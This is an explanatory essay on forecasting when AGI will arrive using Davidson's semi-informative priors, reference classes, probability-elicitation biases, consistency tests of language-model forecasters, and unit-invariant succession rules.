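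We would see preparations for settling Mars long before it happened. For events like this, Davidson suggests using the model to forecast when clear signs of the event will appear, because their absence already rules out the event itself in the near future.

### Transformations of work and society

AGI would probably transform work and society, and very few technologies have done that. Davidson proposes the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution as candidates. Two transformations in 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, which would make AGI extremely unlikely in any given year.

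Davidson thinks that calculation is too pessimistic because technology advances much faster now than in ancient times. The alternative is to assume that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so that a 2% improvement brings twice the chance of a 1% improvement. In effect, 1957 accounts for between 1/260 and 1/80 of all the progress in the calculation, depending on how much progress one thinks humanity has made in total. With n past transformations, the chance for 1957 is therefore between n/260 and n/80, which for two transformations is between 1/130 and 1/40.

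AGI is only one of the technologies that could bring the next transformation, so its chance cannot exceed the chance of a transformation of any kind. Davidson's report uses the lowest estimate, 1/130, as the upper limit, though Davidson prefers 1/100 in the summary. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still use the highest estimate to defend a limit of 1/40, about three times as high as 1/130.

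There are very few cases to count, and perhaps none, because the two revolutions may not be comparable to AGI. If n is zero, the formula gives AGI a probability of zero. The share of past successes is useless for forecasting a first success for the same reason.

The class also measures a technology's impact and gives little direct evidence of how hard the technology is to build. Davidson thinks the two are related and gives the class some weight. One merit of the class is that it quantifies the common objection that AGI's effects would be too large to be realistic.

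### Notable mathematical conjectures

The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, examined how long notable conjectures had remained open, using a list not explicitly selected for difficulty. It found about a 1-in-170 chance that mathematicians would resolve an open conjecture in the next year of research. Davidson uses this figure directly as an estimate of the first-trial probability.

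A constant chance of 1/170 a year adds up to 45% over a century. Using 1/170 as the first-trial probability in the beta-geometric model gives only 37%. Matching the 45% requires a first-trial probability of about 1/125, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to 7.8%.

Davidson regards this class as the least informative of the four, despite its data. The analogy works best if AGI depends on a single deep insight, such as a new algorithm, and Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. One of the report's academic reviewers was more favourable because they thought the data provide some evidence of how often breakthroughs occur in general.

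The rate is also out of date for mathematics itself. In 2026, AI systems settled other long-open problems besides the Riemann hypothesis. Nature reported that a GPT model had solved a problem about sets of whole numbers that Paul Erdős posed in 1966. Mathematicians who had tried the problem reportedly began by translating it into probability, but the model worked with the original formulation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI that month, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation.

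Forecasts of when a conjecture will be proved should therefore no longer rely on 1/170, which describes decades when people worked without such systems. The figure is still a fair input to Davidson's question, which is how difficult someone in 1956 could reasonably have believed a research problem to be. Replacing it with a rate from 2026 would use AI's achievements as evidence, which Davidson's method deliberately excludes.

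### Combining the four classes

The table sets out the four classes, with the chance of AGI by 2036 that each first-trial probability implies after 64 years of failure.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies | Above 1/3000 | Above 0.5% | Most informative |
| | Conservative estimate 1/300 | 4.2% | |
| | Optimistic estimate 1/50 | 12% | |
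| Technologies attempted in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% | Weakly informative |
| | Stricter limit: below 1/300 | Below 4.2% | |
| Transformations of work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

Davidson did not find a precise formula useful for combining these figures and informally settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The lower end matches the condition of at least a 5% probability in 50 years. The upper end is close to the limits from current technologies and past transformations, which exclude the optimistic estimate of 1/50. Davidson thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

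A footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's website gives another reason for the upper end. If the first-trial probability is much higher than 1/100, decades of failure become strong evidence that AGI is impossible. For example, a forecaster might begin with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10 if it is possible. After 64 failures, the probability that AGI is impossible would rise to 67%, compared with 29% if the first-trial probability were 1/100.

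Davidson's central estimate is 1/300, "perhaps higher", which is about three times the lower end of the range (1/1000) and a third of the upper end (1/100). The ordinary average of the two ends would have given 1/182, because the larger probability dominates, and a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. The geometric mean would have given 1/316 and a 4% chance.

Davidson also sometimes adjusted the inputs after seeing the forecasts they produced, and remarks that 25% in 100 years "feels roughly right" as a conservative view. This is a legitimate way to reach a considered judgement, but it means the 1/300 rests on intuition as well as historical data. Davidson thinks reasonable people could differ from the numbers for each class by a factor of three or more in either direction.

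The variety of classes also affects the choice of α, the number of virtual successes, as Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser pointed out in their joint review of the report. A high α suits a milestone that clearly belongs to one class of about equally hard problems. AGI favours a low α because it has looser links to several classes, whose members vary widely. For example, the range for ambitious technologies is 15 to 148 years.

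### The reference class problem

A single case belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one we use. A 60-year-old runner who smokes belongs to the 60-year-olds, the runners and the smokers, and each group has its own death rate. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that has enough data. This doesn't help with AGI, because the narrowest class is AGI itself, which had no successes for Davidson to count.

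The problem looks most serious for people who define probability as a frequency, since they need a class before they can speak of a probability. Hájek has argued that it also affects other accounts, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. Davidson's probabilities are degrees of belief, so no class has to supply the one correct frequency, but Davidson still needs a reason to rely on one class more than another.

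Davidson also lists several classes that reviewers suggested, but does not work out the first-trial probabilities they would give. These classes include hard business problems, the growth of the world economy, and ancient ambitions such as immortality and making cheap gold from lead. Another is the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, such as flight, which took from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers.

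Flight shows how much the choice of start date matters. Davidson's list gives it 69 years, from 1900 to the Moon landing, but it took more than 2,000 years if we start with the Greeks. A median of 2,000 years would give a first-trial probability of about 1/2000 and a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson can fairly object that most of those centuries contained no sustained research and so no trials. That objection is convincing for flight but less so for gold, which people spent centuries trying to make.

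The boundaries of the classes are vague too. Davidson admits that words such as "ambitious", "high impact" and "serious" leave room for choice. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, so excluding it as unserious relies partly on hindsight, and including it would add a very long failure to the record. A better test would take all the goals that research fields had announced by some past date and track which ones were achieved. This would remove the selection bias, although someone would still have to choose the fields. Davidson encouraged others to find and analyse more data of this kind.

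These choices affect the forecast much more than the shape of the probability curve does. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/3000 to 1/50 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%, whereas Davidson expects any reasonable change of curve to alter that chance by less than a factor of two. A commenter on Epoch AI's explanation of the method defends the model on similar grounds, saying that the forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability and its reference classes.

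Davidson argues that using a few imperfect classes is still better than using none. A forecaster who refuses to choose a class still needs a first-trial probability, and Laplace's 1/2 is worse than anything in the table. Using several classes also shows how much their estimates differ. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) pooled several classes for a different question, the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction or takes over. Freitas-Groff likewise warned that the exercise required subjective judgement and did not recommend treating its results as the final word.

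### What a single probability hides

One of the academic reviewers accepted that Davidson's central estimate was about as reasonable as any other single number, but objected to giving a single number at all. We would assign heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin we know to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, so the probability alone doesn't show how much we know about the coin. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted probability distributions and to choose actions in a way that accounts for the lack of confidence.

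Davidson's reply includes a made-up example in which someone must decide whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away. Not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, one implies AGI is near and four imply it is far away.

Averaging the five distributions gives investing an expected payoff of 3/5, so a person who maximises expected payoff will not invest. The reviewer's rule uses regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative. Across the five distributions, the highest regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so a person who minimises the worst regret will invest. Someone who has seen only the average of the distributions cannot apply this second rule.

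Davidson accepts that combining the distributions suits people who maximise expected payoff but may not suit others. Comparing decision rules properly would have required a much larger project, covering the possible actions and their value at each possible arrival date, so Davidson began with the simplest version.

The beta-geometric model preserves part of what the reviewer wanted. It gives the fair coin an unlimited number of virtual successes and the unknown coin perhaps one, so a run of tails changes only the unknown coin's forecast. This difference disappears when a forecaster reports only the chance of success by a particular date.

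## How people answer questions about probabilities and dates

The conversion formula can be applied to any stated probability, even a careless one. People's answers vary with the wording of the question, sometimes enough to change the first-trial probability by a factor of three.

### Asking for a probability or for a date

An interviewer can ask how likely a milestone is to happen by a given year, such as 2050 (a fixed-years question), or by what year its probability will reach a given level, such as 50% (a fixed-probabilities question). Someone with a settled opinion should describe the same curve of probability over time either way, and the formula can use both kinds of answer.

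Decision analysts have compared the two formats for uncertain quantities in general. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas and colleagues, 2008) used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector. In one format, the sector kept a fixed size, such as a quarter of the disc, and participants looked for the value at which they were equally willing to bet on the quantity falling below it or on the wheel stopping in the sector. In the other format, the value stayed fixed and participants judged the probability that the quantity would fall below it.

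Fixed values had a slight but consistent advantage. Participants' answers moved in the wrong direction less often, and their estimates were more accurate and more precise. Participants also answered slightly faster in this format, and most preferred it.

Health care specialists, who often have to ask doctors how long patients will survive, do not consider the choice of format settled. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* lists this choice among techniques with conflicting evidence. In *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, guidance written for the body that evaluates medicines for the National Health Service in England, Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) also found no conclusive evidence for either format.

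Oakley and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with fixed probabilities, because the interviewer then doesn't have to suggest any values that the expert might cling to. The answers are also spread out enough to fit a curve. Their software needs at least one probability below 40% and one above 60%, whereas fixed-years questions about a remote milestone might produce only 1%, 2% and 4%.

Fixed-probabilities questions can be impossible to answer when the milestone may never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it never will cannot name a date by which it is 50% likely to have happened. That person can still answer a fixed-years question, provided that the scale is fine enough to record small probabilities.

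*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analysed forecasts collected on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Forecasters had to round, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who thinks the probability of an event is 4% answers zero, which makes the first-trial probability zero. Someone who thinks the probability is 6% answers 10%, and for a five-year period the formula then gives a first-trial probability of 1/46 instead of 1/79.

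### Short and long deadlines

People often give nearly the same probability for a short deadline as for a long one, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. The best-known example in forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes the team's study of over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how the team moved its top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters" each year.

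In early 2012 the project asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months. Each forecaster answered only one version, so none could adjust one answer to fit the other. The last two columns below are calculated from the answers.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month figure if the monthly chance were constant | Implied chance in months four to six, if the regime survives the first three |
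|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 64% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 11% |

The regular forecasters probably ignored the deadline. Taken literally, their answers would mean they thought the regime was in great danger for three months and then almost safe. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted this result. He expected people to replace the hard question with an easier one about whether the arguments for or against the regime's fall were stronger. The Syrian question was an extreme case. On other questions, regular forecasters took some account of the deadline, but too little.

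Longer horizons produce a milder version of the problem. Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who judged how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely borders were to change. The instructions reminded everyone that the probability could not fall as the period grew. On average, answers rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 points between 10 and 25.

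Tetlock and colleagues compared these answers with the results of compounding, which assumes the same known chance in every period. Most people who gave a probability of at least 10% for five years gave lower probabilities for the later dates than compounding would give. The researchers suspect that people stay too close to their first answer, although they note that the true risk might have changed over time.

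A forecaster who is unsure of the chance can reasonably give a probability somewhat lower than compounding would. Starting from 10% in 5 years, compounding gives 41% in 25 years, but the beta-geometric model with one virtual success gives 36%.

The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares the average answers with the beta-geometric model's projections from the 10-year answer, again with one virtual success.

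| Period | Proliferation experts | Projected | Other forecasters | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 27% |
| 50 years | 29% | 21% | 30% | 43% |
| 100 years | 40% | 34% | 42% | 60% |

The two groups nearly agree about the century but differ by more than a factor of two about the first decade. Converting only the 10-year answers would make their views of the risk look very different. The experts' answers rise at least as fast as the model's, while the others' rise more slowly than the model's. But there were only 11 experts and 23 others, and some of the others' shortfall may come from disagreement among them, because averaging people who disagree flattens the curve for the same reason that uncertainty about the chance does.

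### Two answers from one forecaster

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters for the first-trial probability. A forecaster gives a milestone a 15% chance of being reached within 5 years and an 18% chance within 20 years. Neither answer looks odd on its own. The table converts each answer separately to a first-trial probability, with each year as a trial and one virtual success.

| | From 15% in 5 years | From 18% in 20 years |
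|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/29 | 1/92 |
| Chance within 5 years | 15% | 5% |
| Chance within 20 years | 41% | 18% |
| Chance within 100 years | 78% | 52% |
| Even odds after | 28 years | 91 years |

Asking a different question has changed the first-trial probability by a factor of three, which is as large as the adjustment Davidson makes for the bias towards successful projects.

The pair passes the two-answer test for the beta-geometric model, since 18% is above 15% and below 48%, the ceiling for a constant chance. But one curve can fit both answers only with about 0.025 virtual successes, far fewer than the 0.5 to 1 that Davidson considers reasonable. That curve gives an 11% chance of success in the first year and 2% in the second, which hardly anyone who gave these two answers would mean.

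### Dividing the future more finely

The list of possible answers can also influence a forecast. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the outcomes the interviewer lists, which they call partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

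Fox and Clemen ran five studies and found the effect both for separate events and for continuous quantities, a category that includes dates. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. The effect should therefore be strong in forecasts of a milestone that nobody has reached, because even specialists know little about when it will come.

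Suppose people start from an equal split among the choices they are given and adjust halfway to what they believe. Someone interviewed at the end of 2026 believes that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving within 30 years. If the choices are "by the end of 2056" and "later or never", the equal split gives the 30 years 50%, so the person answers 35%. If the interviewer divides the 30 years into three decades, there are four choices and the equal split gives the 30 years 75%, so the person's answers for the three decades add up to 47.5%. The first-trial probability is 1/121 for the person's belief, 1/57 for the answer with two choices and 1/34 for the answers with four choices.

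Asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove the effect of how the possible outcomes are listed. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave lower and upper probabilities, and these also depended on the list.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related effect, unpacking, in 1994. Their support theory holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Naming the parts of an event brings evidence for each part to mind, and the parts' probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability given for the whole. For example, people might give a 20% chance of success within 20 years, but give chances for the four five-year periods that add up to 26%. Listing several routes to success can also raise the forecast,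 while listing several ways to fail can lower it.

An interviewer who divides time into periods has to make clear whether each answer should be a conditional or an unconditional chance. Only unconditional chances can be added. If a person means "6%, if it hasn't happened by then" for each of four periods, the total chance is 22%, but adding the answers would give 24%.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* suggests a partial remedy for partition dependence. It models a stated probability as a weighted sum of the person's evidence for the event and a prior belief that all outcomes are equally likely. If the interviewer asks about each deadline separately, always with the choices "by then" and "not by then", the prior adds the same amount to every answer, so subtracting one answer from another removes that amount.

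With the halfway adjustment used above, beliefs of 5% by 2036 and 20% by 2056 become answers of 27.5% and 35%. Both answers are too high, and they differ by 7.5 points instead of 15, so the pull towards an equal split may account for part of scope insensitivity. Differences between several deadlines would all be halved, but they would stay in the right proportion to each other.

### Checks an interviewer can use

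The guidance by Oakley and colleagues covers a closely related problem. A clinical trial may follow patients for only two years when the health service needs to know how many will be alive after ten. Experts therefore have to judge how the risk of death changes over time among patients still alive. This risk corresponds to the chance that a milestone is reached in a given period if it has not been reached already.

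Their training for experts covers one way to misread a survival curve. If the number of surviving patients falls from 100 to 50 after one year and to zero after two, the risk is 50% in the first year and 100% in the second, but the straight line seems to show a constant risk. A forecaster who adds five percentage points for every decade makes the same mistake if they think this describes a constant chance.

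The experts then answer alone, before they see any model's projection or each other's figures. They discuss what might raise the risk and, separately, what might lower it. The interviewer next shows them what a constant risk would imply. In one hypothetical case, it would leave between 6% and 21% of patients alive at the later date. An expert who considers 30% possible must think that the risk could fall, and one who considers 0% possible must think that it could rise. If they don't think so, they should revise their figures. An expert whose whole range lies inside the interval learns nothing from the test, and the interviewer should say so.

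The same approach can be adapted to a milestone in four steps.

1. Ask for the probability by a near date and by a much later one, after the person has read the definition of the milestone but before showing any calculations.
2. Work out the yearly chance implied for each stretch of time, and the date at which each answer alone would imply even odds.
3. Put these figures to the person in plain words and ask what would make the chance rise or fall.
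4. Let the person change either answer, or neither, and record the original answers along with the revised ones.

The invented forecaster would hear that 15% in 5 years amounts to about 3.2% a year, and that 18% in 20 years then leaves only about 0.24% a year for the remaining 15. They would also hear that the five-year answer implies even odds after 28 years, and the 20-year answer after 91. They might keep the 18% and cut the five-year figure to 5%, or keep the 15% and raise the 20-year figure to 40%. They might also have a reason for both answers, such as a promising project that will either succeed or close within five years.

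The interviewer should not choose how to fix an inconsistent pair of answers, because a consistent pair can be less accurate than the original. Compounding the regular forecasters' three-month answer of 40% would have raised their six-month answer from 41% to 64%. This would have made it less accurate, since Assad's regime outlasted both deadlines and fell only in December 2024. Tetlock and colleagues note that when people start with too high a probability, their insensitivity to time can offset the error in this way.

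Oakley and colleagues advise against asking about several dates by default. Once experts have given one figure, they may choose the next just to make the curve look smooth. The two-date check has this weakness, but a second date is worth more for a milestone than for a trial, because patients in a trial supply the early part of the curve and a milestone has no such data. If there are enough forecasters, the interviewer can also give the two dates to different people, as the Good Judgment Project did.

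People can also draw the whole curve. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information each participant saw, so the researchers knew the right answers. Participants were more accurate when they built an entire distribution on a screen than when they answered separate questions about it. In a common version of this method, people place chips in bins. Oakley and colleagues warn that the result is useful only if the bins suit the person's beliefs, and partition dependence is another reason to choose the bins carefully.

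Interviewers who reward accuracy should also consider when the reward arrives. If a question closes as soon as the event happens, forecasters are paid sooner for being right about an early success than for being right about a failure. Someone who prefers money sooner therefore gains by overstating the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has a 25% chance of happening within 20 years, expects any success to come in year 10, and discounts future rewards by 5% a year. The most profitable answer under a standard scoring rule is 35%, which raises the first-trial probability from 1/61 to 1/38.

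*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that time preferences affect real forecasts, though forecasters seem to distort their answers only slightly. It predicts larger distortions at longer horizons and suggests that these may partly explain why forecasts of technological milestones tend to be too optimistic.

In medicine, practice has lagged well behind the advice. A systematic review, *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes*, judged current methods and reporting "not fit for purpose", partly because studies gave too little technical detail for anyone to assess their figures.

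### Coherence tests of AI forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers can test them with hundreds of related questions. Most of the tests check whether the forecasts follow simple rules of probability. The rule for deadlines is the nesting rule. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040, so the probability for 2040 cannot be lower.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test such rules by looking for bets that a model would accept and be certain to lose. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a milestone will be reached by 2030 and a 25% chance that it will be reached by 2040. A bettor can sell the model a one-dollar contract on the 2030 date for 30 cents and buy one from it on the 2040 date for 25 cents. The bettor is certain to gain at least five cents, because whenever the 2030 contract pays the model a dollar, the 2040 contract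 pays the bettor a dollar.

Filbry and colleagues asked models related questions both in separate chats and within one chat. Separate chats are the harder test, because the model has no access to its earlier answers. They also studied how models revise probabilities given new evidence, as a forecaster must after each failed trial. Models generally broke the rules for updating probabilities, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. When the researchers supplied a starting belief, modern reasoning models could calculate the revised probabilities exactly.

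In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured inconsistencies in forecasts by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with news search. They took 1,587 questions from a public forecasting benchmark and generated related ones, including opposites, complete lists of alternatives, and chains of nested events. The model answered each question separately, and its answers broke every consistency rule the researchers tested. They then trained a smaller model to read the answers to related questions and the reasoning behind them, then revise the answers together. The revisions reduced nesting violations by 83% and improved the forecasts' accuracy score by 9%.

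Other methods also made the answers consistent, but not always more accurate. An untrained language model and a purely mathematical adjustment each removed every violation, but the model made the accuracy score 4% worse and the adjustment improved it by only 3%. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning behind the answers from their trained model, it improved the score by 3% instead of 9%. Interviewers therefore have a reason to ask people why they gave their answers before helping to reconcile them.

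The nesting rule detects only the crudest mistakes about deadlines. The invented forecaster's 15% and 18% satisfy it, and so do the regular forecasters' 40% and 41% for Syria. A language model could pass every nesting test even if its answers barely depended on the length of the period. To detect that, a tester would have to ask about several deadlines in separate chats and compare the yearly chances that the answers imply.

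## Changing the length of a trial

The calculations so far have mostly counted each calendar year as one trial, but a trial could equally well be a month or two years. The choice should not affect the forecast, because it only changes how finely the forecaster divides the same stretch of time, but under Laplace's rule it does. Before any failures, the rule puts the chance of success within n trials at n/(n + 1), so shorter trials raise the chance of success within ten years by increasing the number of trials in that period.

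| Length of a trial | Trials in ten years | Chance of AGI within the first ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 | 83% |
| One year | 10 | 91% |
| One month | 120 | 99% |
| One day | 3,652 | 99.97% |

Davidson treats this as an objection to the rule separate from its excessive optimism, and points out that no unit is obviously correct.

### Why the unit matters

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long the trial lasts. Before any research has taken place, a forecaster who uses one-year trials therefore puts the chance of success in the first year at 50%. One who uses one-month trials gives the first month a 50% chance, which makes the chance for the first year 12/13, or 92%.

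A forecaster who counts in years and one who counts in months would both say that they treated every value of p as equally likely, but p is a yearly chance for the first and a monthly chance for the second. A monthly chance of 1/2 amounts to a yearly chance of 99.98%. The forecaster who counts in months therefore thinks it 50% likely that the yearly chance is above 99.98%, while the one who counts in years thinks it only 0.02% likely.

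Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with an invented region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Two seismologists, Ada and Byron, use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. (An earthquake counts as a success here.)

- Ada treats the decade as a single trial. After one failure, the chance of an earthquake in the next trial is 1/3, so the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3.
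- Byron treats each year as a trial. The chance of ten more quiet years is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, which comes to 11/21, or 52%.

Ada and Byron have the same data but started from different beliefs. Before the record began, Ada's choice of unit implied a 1/2 chance that the milestone would not be reached in the first decade, and Byron's implied a 1/11 chance.

The ten years of data have already brought their answers closer together, and a longer record almost removes the difference. After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 19.5% chance of success in the next 16 years with two-year trials, 19.8% with one-year trials and 20.0% with monthly trials.

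The length of a trial also matters less when there are past successes. Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* gives the example of a trick coin that landed on heads four times in the past year. The chance of no heads next week is 90.7% if someone tosses the coin weekly, 90.8% if daily and 90.9% if every minute. Trial length affects forecasts of a first success more because their record contains only failures.

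### Fixing the period first

Davidson solves this by first choosing the probability of success over a period of years, then deriving the first-trial probability from it. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance of success within the first 20 years. With one virtual success, the conversion formula β = n(1 − q)/q gives the number of virtual failures for either unit.

| | Yearly trials | Monthly trials |
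|---|---|---|
| Trials in 20 years | 20 | 240 |
| Virtual failures (β) | 180 | 2,160 |
| First-trial probability | 1/181 | 1/2,161 |
| Chance within the first year | 1/181 | 12/2,172 = 1/181 |
| Chance within 50 years | 50/230 = 21.7% | 600/2,760 = 21.7% |
| Chance in the next 10 years after 30 years of failure | 10/220 = 4.5% | 120/2,640 = 4.5% |

The match is exact. To prove this, suppose we split every trial into k shorter ones. For example, k is 12 when we go from years to months.

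1. The stated period now contains kn trials instead of n. The conversion formula gives kn(1 − q)/q virtual failures, which is kβ.
2. Any other period of m old trials now contains km new ones. The chance of success within it is km/(kβ + km), which equals m/(β + m), the same as before.
3. If f old trials have already failed, they count as kf new failures. The chance for the next m old trials is km/(kβ + kf + km), or m/(β + f + m), which is also unchanged.

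The first-trial probability has to change with the length of a trial. A forecaster who switched to monthly trials but kept the first-trial probability at 1/181 would give a 10% chance of success within 20 months and a 77% chance within 50 years.

The yearly and monthly models match exactly only when the number of virtual successes, α, is 1. The chance of getting through a year without success is the monthly chance of failure raised to the 12th power. When α is 1, raising it to that power turns one beta distribution into another. For other values of α, the result is close to a beta distribution but not exactly one, so the two models cannot agree at every date.

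The differences are tiny. With half a virtual success and a 10% chance in 20 years, the chance within a century is 32.17% if each trial lasts 20 years and 32.16% if trials are extremely short. Even a forecaster who starts with a 50% chance for the first year gets 82.4% for the first decade with yearly trials and 82.0% with extremely short ones. Davidson considers the effect negligible if more than five trials fall between the start date and the present, and more than five between the present and the date of the forecast. In the report's calculations, Davidson used trials so short that dividing them further changed none of the results.

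All this applies only when the forecaster divides the same quantity into shorter or longer trials. If each trial is a unit of research effort instead of time, some years contain many more trials than others, and the forecast can change considerably.

### The continuous limit

As trials become shorter, the number of virtual failures grows, but the total time they represent stays the same. In the example above, that time is 180 years, or 2,160 months. We can call it τ (tau) and write the model without trials.

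With one virtual success, the chance that n trials all fail is β/(β + n). Multiplying the top and bottom by the length of a trial turns this into τ/(τ + t), where τ is β times the length of a trial and t is the time that has passed.

For other values of α, consider a very short trial of length d that begins after a time s without success. Its chance of success is about αd/(τ + s). Multiplying together the chances that all such trials fail, from the start date up to time t, gives

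P(no success by t) = (1 + t/τ)^(−α).

We can think of τ as a period of failed effort that the forecaster imagines took place before the start date. Real failures add to it, so after s years without success, τ + s replaces τ. The chance of success per year starts at about α/τ and has halved after τ years without success.

With one virtual success, τ is also the time when the chance of success reaches 50%. With half a virtual success, the chance is only 29% at τ and reaches 50% at 3τ.

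The continuous version makes the conversion easier when α is not 1, because the forecaster no longer has to search for β on a spreadsheet. If the forecaster gives a probability q of success within T years, then

τ = T/[(1 − q)^(−1/α) − 1].

For 10% in 20 years, τ is 180 years with one virtual success and about 85 years with half a virtual success.

Laplace's rule has one virtual failure whatever the length of a trial, so τ always equals the length of one trial. Switching from yearly to monthly trials changes the forecast because it cuts τ from a year to a month.

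### Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule

Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule that does not depend on the unit of time and does not require the forecaster to judge how hard the milestone is. They assume that successes arrive at a constant but unknown rate, λ, and look for a prior, or starting belief, about λ that has the same form whether we measure λ per year or per month. The result is the scale-invariant prior. Its density at λ is proportional to 1/λ, so it gives the same weight to rates between one per thousand years and one per hundred years as to rates between one per hundred years and one per ten.

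There are infinitely many such tenfold ranges, so the total weight is infinite and the prior is not a true probability distribution. It still gives usable forecasts once there has been a success. If there were S successes in the past T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). But if S is zero, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the event will not happen, no matter how long we wait.

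Sevilla and Erdil found two ways to deal with a record of only failures. The first, which they credit to Eric Neyman, applies Laplace's rule to ever shorter trials. If we divide the past T years into N trials, the chance of no success in the next t years is (N + 1)/(N + 1 + Nt/T). As N grows, this approaches 1/(1 + t/T).

The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to simpler computer programs. They considered only programs that print some number of zeros (failures) followed by ones forever, with less weight on programs that print more zeros. Both approaches lead to the same rule:

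P(no success in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−1).

Ada and Byron would now both give a 1/2 chance of another quiet decade. Sevilla and Erdil also applied the rule to Chile, where the last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more had been about seven years earlier. They calculated a 51.7% chance of another within the next seven and a half years.

The rule is the continuous model with one virtual success and τ set to zero, so only the real failures count. In effect, it avoids choosing between years and months by using the shortest possible trial, which has the most optimistic starting belief. The table shows the chance of success in the next ten years, with one virtual success throughout.

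| Years of failure so far | Laplace, monthly trials | Laplace, yearly trials | Time-invariant rule | 10% in the first 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 91% | Undefined | 5.3% |
| 1 | 90% | 83% | 91% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 64 | 13.5% | 13.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.84% |

In 1957, after one year of AI research, the time-invariant rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the next decade. After 64 years of research, its forecast is still more than three times that of someone who initially gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

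Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this weakness. They say their rule is no more aggressive than Laplace's, but warn that it gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it to forecast a period much longer than the record. Where suitable reference classes exist, they consider Davidson's method a solid choice, though they would like a more rigorous way to choose the number of virtual successes. The advantage of their own rule is that it is quick to apply.

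They also describe Jonas Moss's proposal to decide which unit is natural for the problem, apply Laplace's equal weighting to that unit and convert the result to any other unit. In the continuous model, this means using one virtual success and setting τ to the length of the natural unit. Choosing a century, for example, amounts to assigning a 50% chance of success within 100 years, so the forecaster still has to make the judgement that Davidson's method requires.

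Sempere (2023) planned to test Laplace's rule by counting how many of a set of mathematical conjectures had been resolved after three, five and ten years. If the rule did badly, Sempere would consider using the time-invariant version or adding virtual results. The time-invariant version could not help much with old conjectures. For one open for 20 years, it raises the chance of a resolution within three years only from 12.5% to 13.0%. Extra virtual failures could change the forecast much more, by lowering it. The later counts will be hard to interpret because mathematicians now have AI systems that can settle long-open problems.

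### Gott's formula for durations

The same formula appears in J. Richard Gott's well-known method for predicting how long things last, which the astrophysicist published in 1993. If something has lasted T years so far, Gott gives it a probability of 1/(1 + Y) of lasting at least another YT years. With t = YT, this becomes (1 + t/T)^(−1), the time-invariant rule for a record without successes. In a forecast of AGI, the thing that has lasted is the period without AGI, which would end with a success.

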